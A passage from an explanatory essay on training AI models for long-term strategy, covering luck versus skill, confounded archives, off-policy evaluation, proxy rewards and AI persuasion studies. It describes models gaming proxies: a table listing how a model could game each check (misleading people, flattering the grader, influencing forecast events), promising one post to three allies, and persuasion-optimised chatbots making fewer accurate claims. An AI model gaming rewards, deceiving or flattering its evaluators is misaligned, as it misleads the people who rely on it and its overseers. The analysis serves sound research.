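Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that the effect of chief executives almost disappears under more realistic assumptions about chance, whichever method one uses. But Keller and colleagues confirmed a large effect in 2022 with a much bigger sample, according to FORRT's *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance*, an entry in a register of replications.

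Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, designed a test to distinguish leaders' effects from luck that persists for several years. They kept each organisation's results as they were but shuffled the order in which its leaders served. If leaders matter, the real order should fit the results better than the shuffled ones. The test is needed because even mayors with shuffled terms appeared to explain 61% of the variation in employment growth in Berry and Fowler's data on US cities.

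For chief executives at nearly 600 companies, the real order of leaders fitted the data significantly better than shuffled orders for only one of nine outcomes, the company's cash holdings. National leaders did affect economic growth, accounting for about 24% of its variation within countries, although Berry and Fowler found little sign of this in democracies. Chief executives' decisions may still be important. If large companies hire people of similar ability, their results would differ little even if a bad choice would be disastrous.

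If luck is independent from year to year, a chief executive who is one standard deviation above average (better than about five in six others) would need about nine years to reach a t-value of 2 on Quigley and Graffin's figures, and 42 to 55 years on Fitza's 2014 figures. The average chief executive in Quigley and Graffin's data supplied between five and six years of data. So even on the more optimistic estimate, one tenure is usually too short to judge one leader.

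Sport is a more favourable setting because it has clear goals and many matches. Berry and Fowler found that coaches mattered in every sport they studied, but they could not distinguish any American football coach from an average one on the first four seasons alone. Adam Walsh had the best first season on record, in 1945, yet at least one coach did as well in 62% of simulated leagues where all coaches were equally good. By contrast, only 5 of 10,000 simulated leagues produced a record as good as Bill Belichick's over 17 seasons with the New England Patriots.

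### Fund managers

Fund managers leave even better records, with a published return every month and thousands of competitors. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied 3,156 US funds from 1984 to 2006. They calculated the average monthly gap between each fund's returns and those of a mix of passive investments with similar risks, then subtracted that gap from the fund's returns to remove any effect of skill. They then drew 273 months at random from the record, using the same months for every fund, and recalculated each fund's performance. They repeated this 10,000 times to estimate how good the best funds would look if only luck separated them.

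After costs, only about the top 2% of real funds did as well as their counterparts in the simulations. Before costs, the best funds did better than luck would explain and the worst did worse, which is some evidence of skill. Fama and French estimate that managers' true ability had a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. If luck moved a fund's result by 5 percentage points in a typical year, a manager whose skill added 1.25 percentage points a year would need 64 years to reach a t-value of 2.

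Drawing the same months for every fund was important because funds rise and fall together. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (2016) compared this procedure on UK funds with an older one that ignores this correlation and so understates how much returns can vary by luck. Before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck under the older procedure, and all of them failed under the one that preserves the correlation.

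Fama and French's test can also miss real skill. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Harvey and Liu (2022) built artificial five-year records, so they knew which funds were skilled. In their main example, the test detected the presence of skill at most 22.4% of the time, even when every fund had a complete record. The best skilled fund had an average t-value of 2.94, and the best unskilled fund had one of 2.65. A developer that rewarded the top performers in such a group would often be rewarding luck.

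### Ways to reduce the noise

The obvious remedy is more trials, which need not all test the same plan. Fama and French could estimate how widely skill varies to within about half a percentage point because they had data on thousands of funds, though they could say little about most individual managers. A developer could similarly pool thousands of company records to test a general habit, such as keeping large cash reserves. But pooling adds little when all the companies share one economy, and companies with large reserves may differ from the rest in other ways.

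Measuring outcomes more finely gives more information per trial. Suppose a better campaign plan adds half a percentage point to a candidate's vote share, while luck typically moves it by 4 points. In an evenly balanced race, the plan raises the chance of victory from 50% to 55%. A developer would need about 780 elections to detect this by recording only wins and losses, but about 500 by recording vote shares. The gap is much larger in lopsided races. If the candidate starts 8 points short of winning, the developer would need more than 3,000 elections with wins and losses, but still about 500 with vote shares, because the candidate loses nearly every election and the size of the loss still provides information about the plan.

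Berry and Fowler's results from sport are consistent with a modest gain from using a finer measure. In professional American football, coaches explained about 25% of the variation in margin of victory and 21% in victories. But a finer measure can also reflect something other than skill at winning. In college basketball, coaches had a larger effect on points scored and points conceded than on the margin between them, because some coaches prefer a faster game, where both teams score more. A model rewarded for points scored might learn to play faster without getting better at winning.

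Measuring returns more often does not shorten the wait. If the investor with the 44-year wait reported monthly instead of yearly returns, there would be twelve times as many results, but the edge in each month would be much smaller relative to the noise. These two effects cancel, so the wait would still be 44 years. Monthly returns help in estimating the noise, but not the size of the edge.

The most powerful remedy is often to compare each result with a baseline that faced the same shocks. In Fama and French's data, the market's return explained 99% of the monthly variation in the combined return of all the funds, and subtracting a suitable benchmark removes most of that variation. Berry and Fowler adjusted each team's results for the quality of its opponents, whether it played at home, and the year.

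With a baseline, a shared economy can even help. If a developer assigns two plans at random to companies in the same economy, a recession that hurts both groups equally lowers both averages but leaves the difference between them unchanged. With a correlation of 0.1 between companies' outcomes, the number of companies needed for each plan falls from nearly 1,600 to about 1,400, because the shared tenth of the variance cancels.

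But the recession may not hurt both groups equally. If one plan relies on borrowing and the other on savings, the comparison mainly shows which plan is better in a recession, and adding a thousand more companies from the same years would not show which is better in a boom. A baseline also doesn't remove bad luck that affects only one company, such as a lawsuit over a predecessor's decision.

The strategy can also change the baseline. The supermarket chain might judge a new store by comparing it with the chain's older stores nearby, which face the same local economy. But if the new store takes customers from the older ones, their sales will fall, and the new store will look better than it is.

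## Why can the record of past strategies mislead?

A developer that cannot wait two years for new outcomes could train on old ones. Companies, political parties and governments have left records of many thousands of decisions whose results are already known. Using these records avoids the delay, and a large set averages out much of the luck. The records are still confounded, because people's reasons for choosing a strategy often affected its results too.

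### A strategy that looks better and is worse

Suppose an archive covers 200 firms. Half of them expanded boldly and half cautiously.

| | Bold firms that succeeded | Cautious firms that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Strong markets | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Weak markets | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All markets | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

Bold firms did better than cautious firms overall but worse in both strong and weak markets. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because most of the bold firms were in strong markets, where both kinds of firm usually succeed, and most of the cautious firms were in weak ones.

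If the archive leaves out the state of the market, a model that learns from it will recommend boldness. Suppose all 200 firms then follow that advice. The success rate will be 70% among the 100 firms in strong markets and 20% among the 100 in weak markets, or 45% overall. The firms managed 50% without the advice and would have reached 55% if they had all been cautious. A bigger archive would not help, because with 20 million firms in the same proportions, the success rates would still be 60% for bold firms and 40% for cautious ones, and the developer would be more confident in the wrong answer.

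In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) describe the difference as one between seeing and doing. Seeing gives the success rate among firms that chose boldness (60%), while doing gives the rate if somebody made firms bold (45%). Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee argue that more data, memory and computing power will not be enough to solve every decision problem, partly because an answer about seeing may not answer a question about doing.

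According to *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers generally assume there are no hidden common causes. This is reasonable when a program picks its own moves in a game, because nothing outside the program's view influences the choice, but much less so for records of other people's decisions. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) points out that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or even impossible.

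Private information is probably the most common hidden cause in politics. Suppose a councillor hears that a scandal is about to destroy the party leadership, breaks with the leaders a month before the news comes out, and later wins national office. If the timing were luck, other careers in the archive would balance it out, but councillors who break with their leaders often know something. Such breaks therefore look wiser in the archive than they would be for a councillor who had heard nothing.

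*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates hidden factors that the expert could see from those that nobody could. A model can sometimes infer the first kind from the expert's earlier behaviour. For example, if the councillor had spent the previous month quietly meeting rival factions, a model given the diary might predict that something was coming. But the diary may not show those meetings, because politicians have good reasons to leave them out.

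### Failures that leave no record

The record may also omit many failures. Jerker Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) shows that a risky practice with no effect on average performance can look beneficial to anyone who observes only the survivors.

Suppose 1,000 cautious firms each earn 5% on their capital. Another 1,000 firms take large risks, and half of them earn 25% while the other half lose 15%, so they also average 5%. If the losing firms go bankrupt and disappear from the record, the remaining risky firms average 25%, and risk-taking appears to multiply profits by five. Denrell argues that the same bias makes firms that put all their resources into one project look better than firms that diversify, and poorly informed practices look better than well-informed ones, because concentrated investment and poorly informed practices both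 produce more variable results.

Krakovsky (2004) reports that the idea came to Denrell at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker described them as unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought these traits were also necessary to fail spectacularly, since a founder with a bad idea loses far more money by persisting and persuading others to invest. Failures also go missing from the record when organisations promote managers whose risks succeeded and dismiss the others.

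Adding the missing failures to the record would solve only part of the problem, because people describe the same behaviour differently once they know how it ended. In Denrell's view, they tend to call a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it did not. Language models learn about strategy largely from text written after the event, so they may learn to praise whatever succeeded.

A learner can also bias the record through its own choices. Denrell notes that people avoid options that turned out badly before. If a model tries a low-price plan once, fails through bad luck and never tries it again, it gets no later results to correct its low estimate of the plan. A plan that succeeded by luck gets more trials, which will eventually show that the first result was luck.

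### Rivals who adapt, and the path not taken

Even a complete and unbiased archive can go out of date when someone acts on the strategy it supports. Suppose the supermarket chain's most profitable stores are in small towns that its rivals ignored. If the chain opens fifty more of them, the rivals will start opening stores in small towns too. The archive contains no example of this response because the rivals had no reason to respond before the expansion.

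It is hard to tell from the record how much rivals contribute to a strategy's decline. Rules for picking stocks tend to earn less after researchers publish them, which may be because other investors start using them. But the returns of unpublished rules that a computer found by searching old data fall by about as much.

Records of past strategies don't show what would have happened under the options nobody chose. If a company buys a competitor and its shares fall over the next three years, they might have fallen further without the purchase. NBER's *Evidence on the Long-Run Effects of Mergers* explains why the usual substitutes for this missing outcome are unreliable. Companies that merge may differ in unrecorded ways from those that don't, and the share price on the day of the announcement also reacts to whatever else the bid reveals. Measuring over a longer period captures more of the merger's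 effects, but also more of everything else that happened to the company.

Bareinboim and colleagues place questions about a particular case at a third level, which they call imagining. Their example is whether braking hard prevented an accident. Even a perfect experiment on thousands of firms measures only the average effect of boldness, so it can't establish whether a particular bold firm that failed would have succeeded with more caution. Most questions about history are of this kind. Nobody can observe how the Cuban missile crisis would have ended if the United States had bombed the missile sites.

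### Reweighting old decisions

Machine-learning researchers call the task of judging a new strategy from records of an old one off-policy evaluation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The basic method gives each old case a weight:

weight = probability that the new policy makes the recorded choice / probability that the old policy made it

In strong markets, firms in the archive were bold 80% of the time. If the new policy is to be bold 50% of the time, each bold firm gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each cautious firm gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The 80 bold firms then count as 50, and the 20 cautious firms also count as 50. The weighted success rate is 75%, which is correct because it is halfway between the two groups' success rates of 70% and 80%.

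The method fails if the archive does not record the market. The developer would then know only that half of all firms were bold, and would evaluate a policy of always being bold by giving bold firms a weight of 2 and cautious firms a weight of zero. The estimate would be 60%, but the true figure is 45%.

Long strategies add a second problem, even when the archive records everything. As with outdated attempts at long plans, the weights for successive decisions multiply and become extreme. The number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative is:

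effective number ≈ number of cases / average squared weight

Suppose every decision in a campaign has two options. Past campaigners picked each one half the time, and the new policy picks one of them 90% of the time. The weight for each decision is then either 1.8 or 0.2, and the average squared weight is 1.64 for one decision and 1.64^*T* for *T* decisions.

| Decisions per campaign | Effective number, from a million recorded campaigns |
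|---|---|
| 1 | 610,000 |
| 10 | 7,100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 30 | fewer than 1 |

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, proposed a way to avoid the long product. They estimate how often the new policy would visit each situation, rather than how likely it is to produce a whole sequence. Their example is a ring of positions. The old policy usually moves clockwise and the new one usually moves counterclockwise, so the two produce very different sequences. But both visit every position equally often in the long run, so only the single step taken at each position needs a correction.

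The remedy works only if the archive records each situation fully and the old policy visited every situation the new one would reach. Those conditions are easy to meet on a ring, but political records rarely cover that much.

In language-model training, each fragment of text counts as a decision, so the weight of an outdated attempt can be the product of thousands of ratios. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *VESPO* that developers usually limit each fragment's weight separately or average over the length of the answer, which makes the weights less extreme but introduces some bias. Their method reduces extreme weights smoothly, and it kept training stable through up to 64 successive updates from one batch of attempts.

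Researchers disagree about how much correction such training needs. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) found that developers can often leave out the importance weights, because stability comes from limiting how far the model moves from the one that made the attempts. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that small mismatches still matter because they add up over a long answer. In either case, the attempts come from a very similar model, and the developer knows the probability of every choice in them. With an archive of human careers, a developer would have to estimate how likely each politician was to make each choice, and the model being trained might act very differently from any of the politicians.

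### Copying the expert

A model could learn to do what successful strategists did instead of learning from outcomes. This approach, called imitation learning, can go wrong even when the experts are excellent. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from recordings that show both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, a rule that predicts the driver's behaviour almost perfectly. When it drives, it fails to brake for pedestrians, because the light stays off until somebody brakes.

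Extra information made the model worse, and testing it on more recordings would not have exposed the mistake. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment with the same pattern. It compared two models, only one of which received the car's recent path as input. That model was better at predicting the expert's actions in recordings it had not trained on. But when the models drove, it covered about half the distance the other did and had 6.5 collisions on average, compared with 3.4, though both collision figures varied widely.

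A hidden cause can have a similar effect. In an example from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), an eastward gust of wind moves a compass needle and also makes the expert turn right. The imitator learns to turn right whenever the compass points east.

Political archives record many effects of decisions that a model could mistake for reasons. For example, politicians who have privately decided to run for national office often hire a speechwriter before they announce it. A model that imitated them might learn to recommend running once a speechwriter has joined the staff. It would predict past politicians' announcements well, but it would be useless to a councillor deciding whether to run.

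To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues train a model that can ignore any combination of its inputs, then test different combinations. They either let the model act and measure its reward, or ask the expert what to do in situations where different combinations lead to different actions. Measuring reward still depends on outcomes that are slow and scarce. Asking the expert is practical for strategy, since a developer can ask an experienced politician about a hypothetical campaign. But the answer only shows what the politician would do, and the politician may be wrong.

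### Randomised trials

A randomised trial removes confounding by assigning the choice at random. If a coin flip had decided which of the 200 firms were bold, about half the firms in each kind of market would have been bold, and the totals would have been near 45% and 55%. Randomising works even if nobody knows that the state of the market matters.

A randomized experiment requires someone who controls the choice and is willing to leave it to chance in many similar cases, which must have little effect on one another. Prices and advertising messages usually meet these conditions. Regional rollouts meet them less well, because there are fewer regions than customers and people cross regional boundaries. A trial in three towns may also fail to provoke the response from rivals that a national rollout would.

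US political campaigns run randomised trials in which they show an ad to some survey respondents and then ask how they will vote. According to the corrected figures in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, the standard deviation of the ads' true effects was 1.4 percentage points in 2018 and 0.3 to 0.5 points in 2020, or roughly half the average effect. So some ads are considerably better than others, and a trial can help a campaign find them. But the features associated with stronger ads in 2018 were not associated with stronger ads in 2020, so even an archive of perfect experiments may be a poor guide to the next election. The trials also measure survey answers, and according to the errata, the effect in the field is about a hundredth as large as the effect in the survey.

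Randomized experiments are impractical for larger strategic choices. A government will not decide at random whether to go to war, and a constitution applies to a whole country at once, so there is no comparison group. A company's board could in principle choose its mergers at random, but shareholders would object, and one company makes too few large acquisitions for anyone to learn much from the results.

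### Natural experiments

Chance sometimes settles a choice that researchers could not randomise, such as which company wins a close bidding contest. In *Winning by Losing*, Malmendier, Moretti and Peters (2018) studied close contests in which two or more companies bid for the same target. They used the losing bidder to estimate how the winner would have done without the merger. The comparison is plausible because winners' and losers' share returns had moved closely together for the previous three years. Over the three years after the merger, losers outperformed winners by 24%.

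This is strong evidence that winning such a contest is often a mistake, but weaker evidence about mergers in general, because a contest can lead the winner to pay too much and many mergers have only one bidder.

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) applied the same idea to political institutions and war. It used assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004, because whether an attempt succeeds is partly luck. A country whose autocrat was assassinated was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the following year. Successful assassinations also affected the intensity of small conflicts.

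A natural experiment shows only the effect of whatever chance happened to vary. Jones and Olken's result concerns the sudden death of a leader, and a reformer who wants to know which constitution to adopt would learn little from it. Researchers also have to find natural experiments, and a developer cannot create more of them to train a model on.

### Adjusting for recorded circumstances

The easiest remedy is to compare cases with the same recorded circumstances. If the archive of 200 firms records market conditions, a developer who compares bold and cautious firms within each market will find that caution is 10 points better in both. This works only if the archive records every circumstance that influenced both the choice and the result, and includes both bold and cautious firms in each market.

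Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested how well adjustment works with unusually rich data. They used 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook, with about 7.9 billion observations and more than 5,000 recorded facts about users. They set aside the randomised control groups and tried to recover the effects by comparing users who saw an ad with similar users who did not. The table shows the median increase caused by the ads, as estimated by the experiments and by two adjustment methods.

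| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Machine-learning adjustment | Matching similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method overstated the typical effect on final steps nearly fivefold. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook's system chooses who sees an ad in a split-second auction, using details the company does not normally keep. They mention a researcher who recovered the true effect after building his own ad-buying system and keeping the details of each auction. A historian with a few letters and memoirs is unlikely to adjust for confounding better than a company that records thousands of facts about each user.

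Researchers can also estimate how much a hidden circumstance might distort their conclusions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes sensitivity analysis, which assumes a limit on the hidden influence and calculates the range of results that limit allows. Suppose no limit is assumed for the 200 firms. The 100 cautious firms might all have succeeded or all failed if they had been bold, so universal boldness could have produced anything from 30% to 80% success. Universal caution could likewise have produced 20% to 70%. Without the market data, the archive is therefore consistent with boldness doing anything from lowering the success rate by 40 percentage points to raising it by 60, and more firms would not narrow that range.

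Adjusting for confounders should work better for decisions that AI systems make themselves. A developer could keep everything a model read before it recommended a plan, along with the probability it gave to each alternative. Since the model picks its answer partly at random, it would sometimes give different advice to two clients about whom it had the same information, and no hidden circumstance could explain the difference. Each recommendation would then be a small randomised trial, unless the model nearly always recommended the same plan. Clients who knew something the model did not would sometimes ignore the advice. The developer could still compare clients by the advice they received, but would learn little about the plans if few clients followed it.

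## Which parts of strategy can be checked early?

Even a randomised trial of the eight-year plan would take eight years. To score the plan sooner, a developer needs a proxy, an early measurement used in place of the final outcome. The councillor's poll rating, donations and endorsements are available after one year. It matters a great deal whether the developer uses these measurements alongside the final result or instead of it.

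### Adding a proxy to the outcome

Adding is the safer choice. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to reward progress without changing which strategy is best. The developer gives every situation a number Φ, called its potential, which should be higher the closer the situation is to success. Each step then earns an extra reward:

extra reward = γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

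Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the extra reward is the change in potential.

Suppose winning national office is worth 100 points and losing is worth nothing. The developer sets the potential at 10 for a councillor, 30 for a mayor, 60 for the party's national candidate and 0 once the campaign is over. A councillor who becomes mayor earns 20 points immediately and another 30 on winning the nomination. When the campaign ends, the potential drops from 60 to 0, which subtracts 60 points. If the councillor wins, the total is 20 + 30 − 60 + 100 = 90. A councillor who wins the nomination and the election without becoming mayor also gets 90, and every losing campaign gets −10. The extra rewards add up to −10 whatever the route, so they cannot make a worse plan look better, but they do give the model a signal in the year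 of the mayoral election.

The guarantee depends on subtracting points for lost progress. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded a program for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A campaign model could behave the same way if it earned 20 points for every mayoral election and never lost them. A national campaign with a 15% chance of success would be worth only 15 points, so the model would recommend another term as mayor.

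Extra rewards of this kind help with a long horizon, but they do not make up for missing outcomes. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, they have the same effect as using the potential as the learner's first guess of each situation's value. A good guess saves time, but the learner still needs final results to correct its mistakes. Someone must also supply the guess, unless the learner uses its own current estimate of value as the potential, as in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025). That is practical only if the learner sees enough outcomes to form an estimate.

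According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes in robotics have relied on simpler extra rewards without the guarantee. The risk is limited because an engineer who sees a robot learning a bad behavior can change the reward and restart training the same day.

A developer who cannot wait eight years has to train on the early points alone. The model never receives the 100 points for winning, and no later result cancels the early points, so it learns to maximise the potential itself. This is harmless if the potential of each situation equals the true chance of reaching office from there, because the plan that raises the potential most is then the best plan. Otherwise, the model will learn to exploit the difference between the two.

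### Replacing the outcome

Medical researchers often have to judge a drug before they know how long patients will live, so they use substitutes such as tumour size. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a sound substitute. Once a researcher knows the early measurements, learning which treatment a patient received should not improve the prediction of the final outcome:

chance of outcome, given early measurements and treatment = chance of outcome, given early measurements

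In the campaign, two councillors with the same ratings, donations and endorsements after one year would need to have the same chance of reaching office, regardless of which plan they had followed.

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measurements into a single prediction of the final result. They use old records that contain both early and final results to calculate the average final result for each combination of early measurements and starting characteristics. This average is the surrogate index. Researchers then run a new experiment, wait only for the early measurements, and compare the average index between the treatment and control groups.

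The method needs three assumptions. The new experiment must assign the treatment at random, or as good as random. The early measurements must meet Prentice's criterion. They must also predict the final outcome in the new experiment the same way they did in the old records, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. A randomised trial had followed 5,445 people for nine years and found that the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Without using this result, they built an index from data on 13,725 people in three other places. After a year and a half, the programme's effect on employment so far was 11.7 points, nearly twice the true long-term effect, but the index predicted a long-term effect of 6.1 points. Using it would have saved seven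 and a half years of waiting. After three months, however, the index predicted only 1.1 points.

This example covers only one programme, so Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have proved accurate for particular kinds of treatment. The early data and the old records, even together, cannot show whether Prentice's criterion holds, so somebody has to wait for the final results at least once.

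A plan can raise a proxy that predicts success and still make success less likely. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with death from heart disease, but increased deaths. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that a treatment can have a harmful effect that the proxy misses, such as long-term toxicity.

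The same thing could happen to the councillor. Suppose 40% of past councillors who had a high poll rating after one year went on to reach national office, compared with 20% of the others. A developer uses these figures to compare two plans.

| | Attack the party leaders on television | Build alliances quietly |
|---|---|---|
| Councillors with a high rating after one year | 70% | 40% |
| Chance of office predicted from the rating | 34% | 28% |
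| True chance with a high rating | 24% | 40% |
| True chance with a low rating | 14% | 20% |
| True chance overall | 21% | 28% |

Judged by ratings, the attack looks 6 points better than the other plan, but it is actually 7 points worse because party members are reluctant to nominate someone who embarrassed their leaders. A high rating is still a good sign under either plan, so the developer could not detect this error from the ratings. Measuring support among party members as well might solve the problem.

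More measurements do not remove every error. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a hidden cause of both the proxy and the outcome can bias the prediction, even if the plan affects the outcome only through the proxy. For example, charm may raise councillors' ratings and also help them win elections in other ways. A plan that raises ratings through advertising does not make anyone more charming, so a prediction based on old records will exaggerate its benefit.

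### How often early results mislead

Online companies have unusually good evidence on whether early results predict later ones. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Large platforms run at least 10,000 randomised experiments a year, many for only a week or two, though they care about results over quarters and years. The participants largely agreed that an effect rarely changes from positive to negative over time. Its size is less stable. In one experiment at Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

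*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compared a surrogate index's early predictions with two-month results in 200 experiments at Netflix. The predictions matched the results about 95% of the time, but always predicting no clear effect would have matched them about 79% of the time. The index identified 65% of the changes that the two-month results supported, and about a fifth of the changes it favoured lacked that support.

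Reversals are more common when a company can win attention by disappointing people. Sigerson and colleagues describe a test in which Facebook stopped penalizing clickbait and similar material for some users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group by three months.

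Training a model on an early measure would probably produce more reversals than these experiments did. Engineers mostly test changes that they expect users to like, while training would reinforce anything that raised the model's score, including clickbait. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found some evidence of the difference. A customer-targeting rule that maximised a surrogate index of 18-month revenue did better than the company's existing practice, but rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months brought no detectable improvement.

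The workshop participants generally preferred indices based on past long-term experiments to those based on ordinary records, because of confounding in the records. But few platforms have run enough long experiments to build such an index, and political parties have run almost none that lasted for years.

### Taking the campaign apart

No party has the thousands of comparable eight-year careers it would need to build an index for the whole campaign. But the campaign requires several skills, and some of them have much better checks than the final election.

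| Skill | Early check | Wait | Noise | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts and diagnosing the situation | Official records; small trials of a suggested cause | Minutes for facts, months for causes | Low for facts, high for causes | Report only what is easy to confirm |
| Forecasting events | Whether the event happens | Days to years | High for one forecast, low for hundreds | Choose easy questions, or influence the event |
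| Predicting rivals' responses | What the rival does next | Days to months | Moderate, and rivals may bluff | Predict the obvious, or provoke the response |
| Persuasion and negotiation | Opinions before and after; signed agreements | Minutes to months | Low over thousands of conversations, high for one deal | Mislead people, or concede too much |
| Allocating resources and executing | Randomised comparisons; deadlines and budgets | Days to months | Low for small tasks, higher for large projects | Set easy targets, or neglect unmeasured work |
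| Timing and irreversible commitments | Only partial signs, such as polls | Years | Very high | Prefer moves with a quick visible gain |
| Judging unprecedented situations | Past surprises that the model has not read about | Immediate for old cases, years for new ones | Very high, with few cases | Give a confident account that nobody can refute |
| Choosing and weighing goals | People's considered opinions | No final answer | People disagree | Flatter the grader, or choose easy goals |

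Facts are the simplest to check. If a model reports that turnout in the harbour district fell from 61% to 48%, the election office can confirm it in minutes. If the model adds that turnout fell because the city closed a bus route, a survey can show that residents are angry about the buses. But to find out whether restoring the service would get them to vote again, the city would have to restore it in some randomly chosen neighbourhoods.

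A campaign also raises hundreds of questions with definite answers, such as whether an incumbent will retire by June, and developers already train models on such forecasts. But only forecasts about the path taken can be checked. Suppose a model gives the councillor a 70% chance of winning the nomination after breaking with the party leaders and 40% after staying loyal. The councillor can do only one of these, so the other forecast can never be checked.

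Predictions about rivals have the same limitation. The leaders' reply to a public attack will appear within days, but nobody will learn how they would have answered a private challenge.

In negotiation, quick results are easy to collect but can be worthless. A model rewarded for every signed agreement might promise the same cabinet post to three allies. The developer would record three successes within a month, and two of the allies would learn years later that they weren't getting the post.

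Routine execution can be tested quickly, much as an online shop can test two prices. A political campaign can send two versions of a letter to randomly chosen party members and count the donations a week later. Choosing between a youth organisation and a television studio is harder, because the benefits may arrive in different years.

Commitments are hard to judge from early measurements because these usually omit the options a decision closes off. The councillor's ratings and donations may both rise the day after the break with the leaders, but a post in their cabinet is no longer available. A good proxy would have to subtract the value of that post, but estimating it takes much of the judgment the developer is trying to train.

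In an unprecedented situation, the assumption that the current case is comparable to past ones is weak. For example, if a pandemic prevents rallies and door-to-door visits, the number of volunteers may no longer predict votes as it did in earlier elections.

Goals are even harder to check. Suppose the councillor can reach national office only by abandoning a promise to build public housing. Later events may show how many votes and homes were lost because of the decision, but they will not show how many homes a seat in government is worth.

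### Persuasion, a skill with quick feedback

Persuasion is a strategic skill that developers can check quickly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation. All three experiments took a little over five months in total.

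Researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. In later conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is simpler than reinforcement learning because the chatbot's parameters stay the same, but it uses the same kind of feedback. The method made two open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive on average. The smaller one improved from about 6 points to about 9, which was at least as good as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

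Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect on their persuasiveness. Feedback on what had changed people's minds was more useful than examples of successful persuasion.

The selected replies were also less truthful, with the share of accurate claims falling by 2.2 percentage points in the open models. Between two versions of GPT-4o, persuasiveness rose by 3.5 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 points. The falsehoods were probably a by-product, because the most persuasive models made the most factual claims, true or not, and instructing a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. But the reward depended only on changed opinions, so it did not discourage errors.

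*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models changed opinions in text conversations by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, including four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Speed explained much of the advantage. When a model had to write as briefly and slowly as a human debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

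The same researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. The models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The models were ahead of the human persuaders both times, but their immediate effect was almost seven times as large as their lasting one. A campaign could still use the immediate measurement to choose a chatbot, but not to predict votes months later.

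Changes in attitudes measured by survey may not predict what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points, but it found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. Providing information changed attitudes, but the study found no evidence that it caused the changes in behaviour. A developer who wanted signatures should therefore reward signatures, which arrive as quickly as survey answers.

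In these experiments, the model did not have to choose which issue or side to argue. A councillor has to make those choices, and also decide which voters to approach and whether arguing about immigration today will drive away an important ally in five years. Nine-minute conversations give no feedback on those decisions.

### Long projects made of short ones

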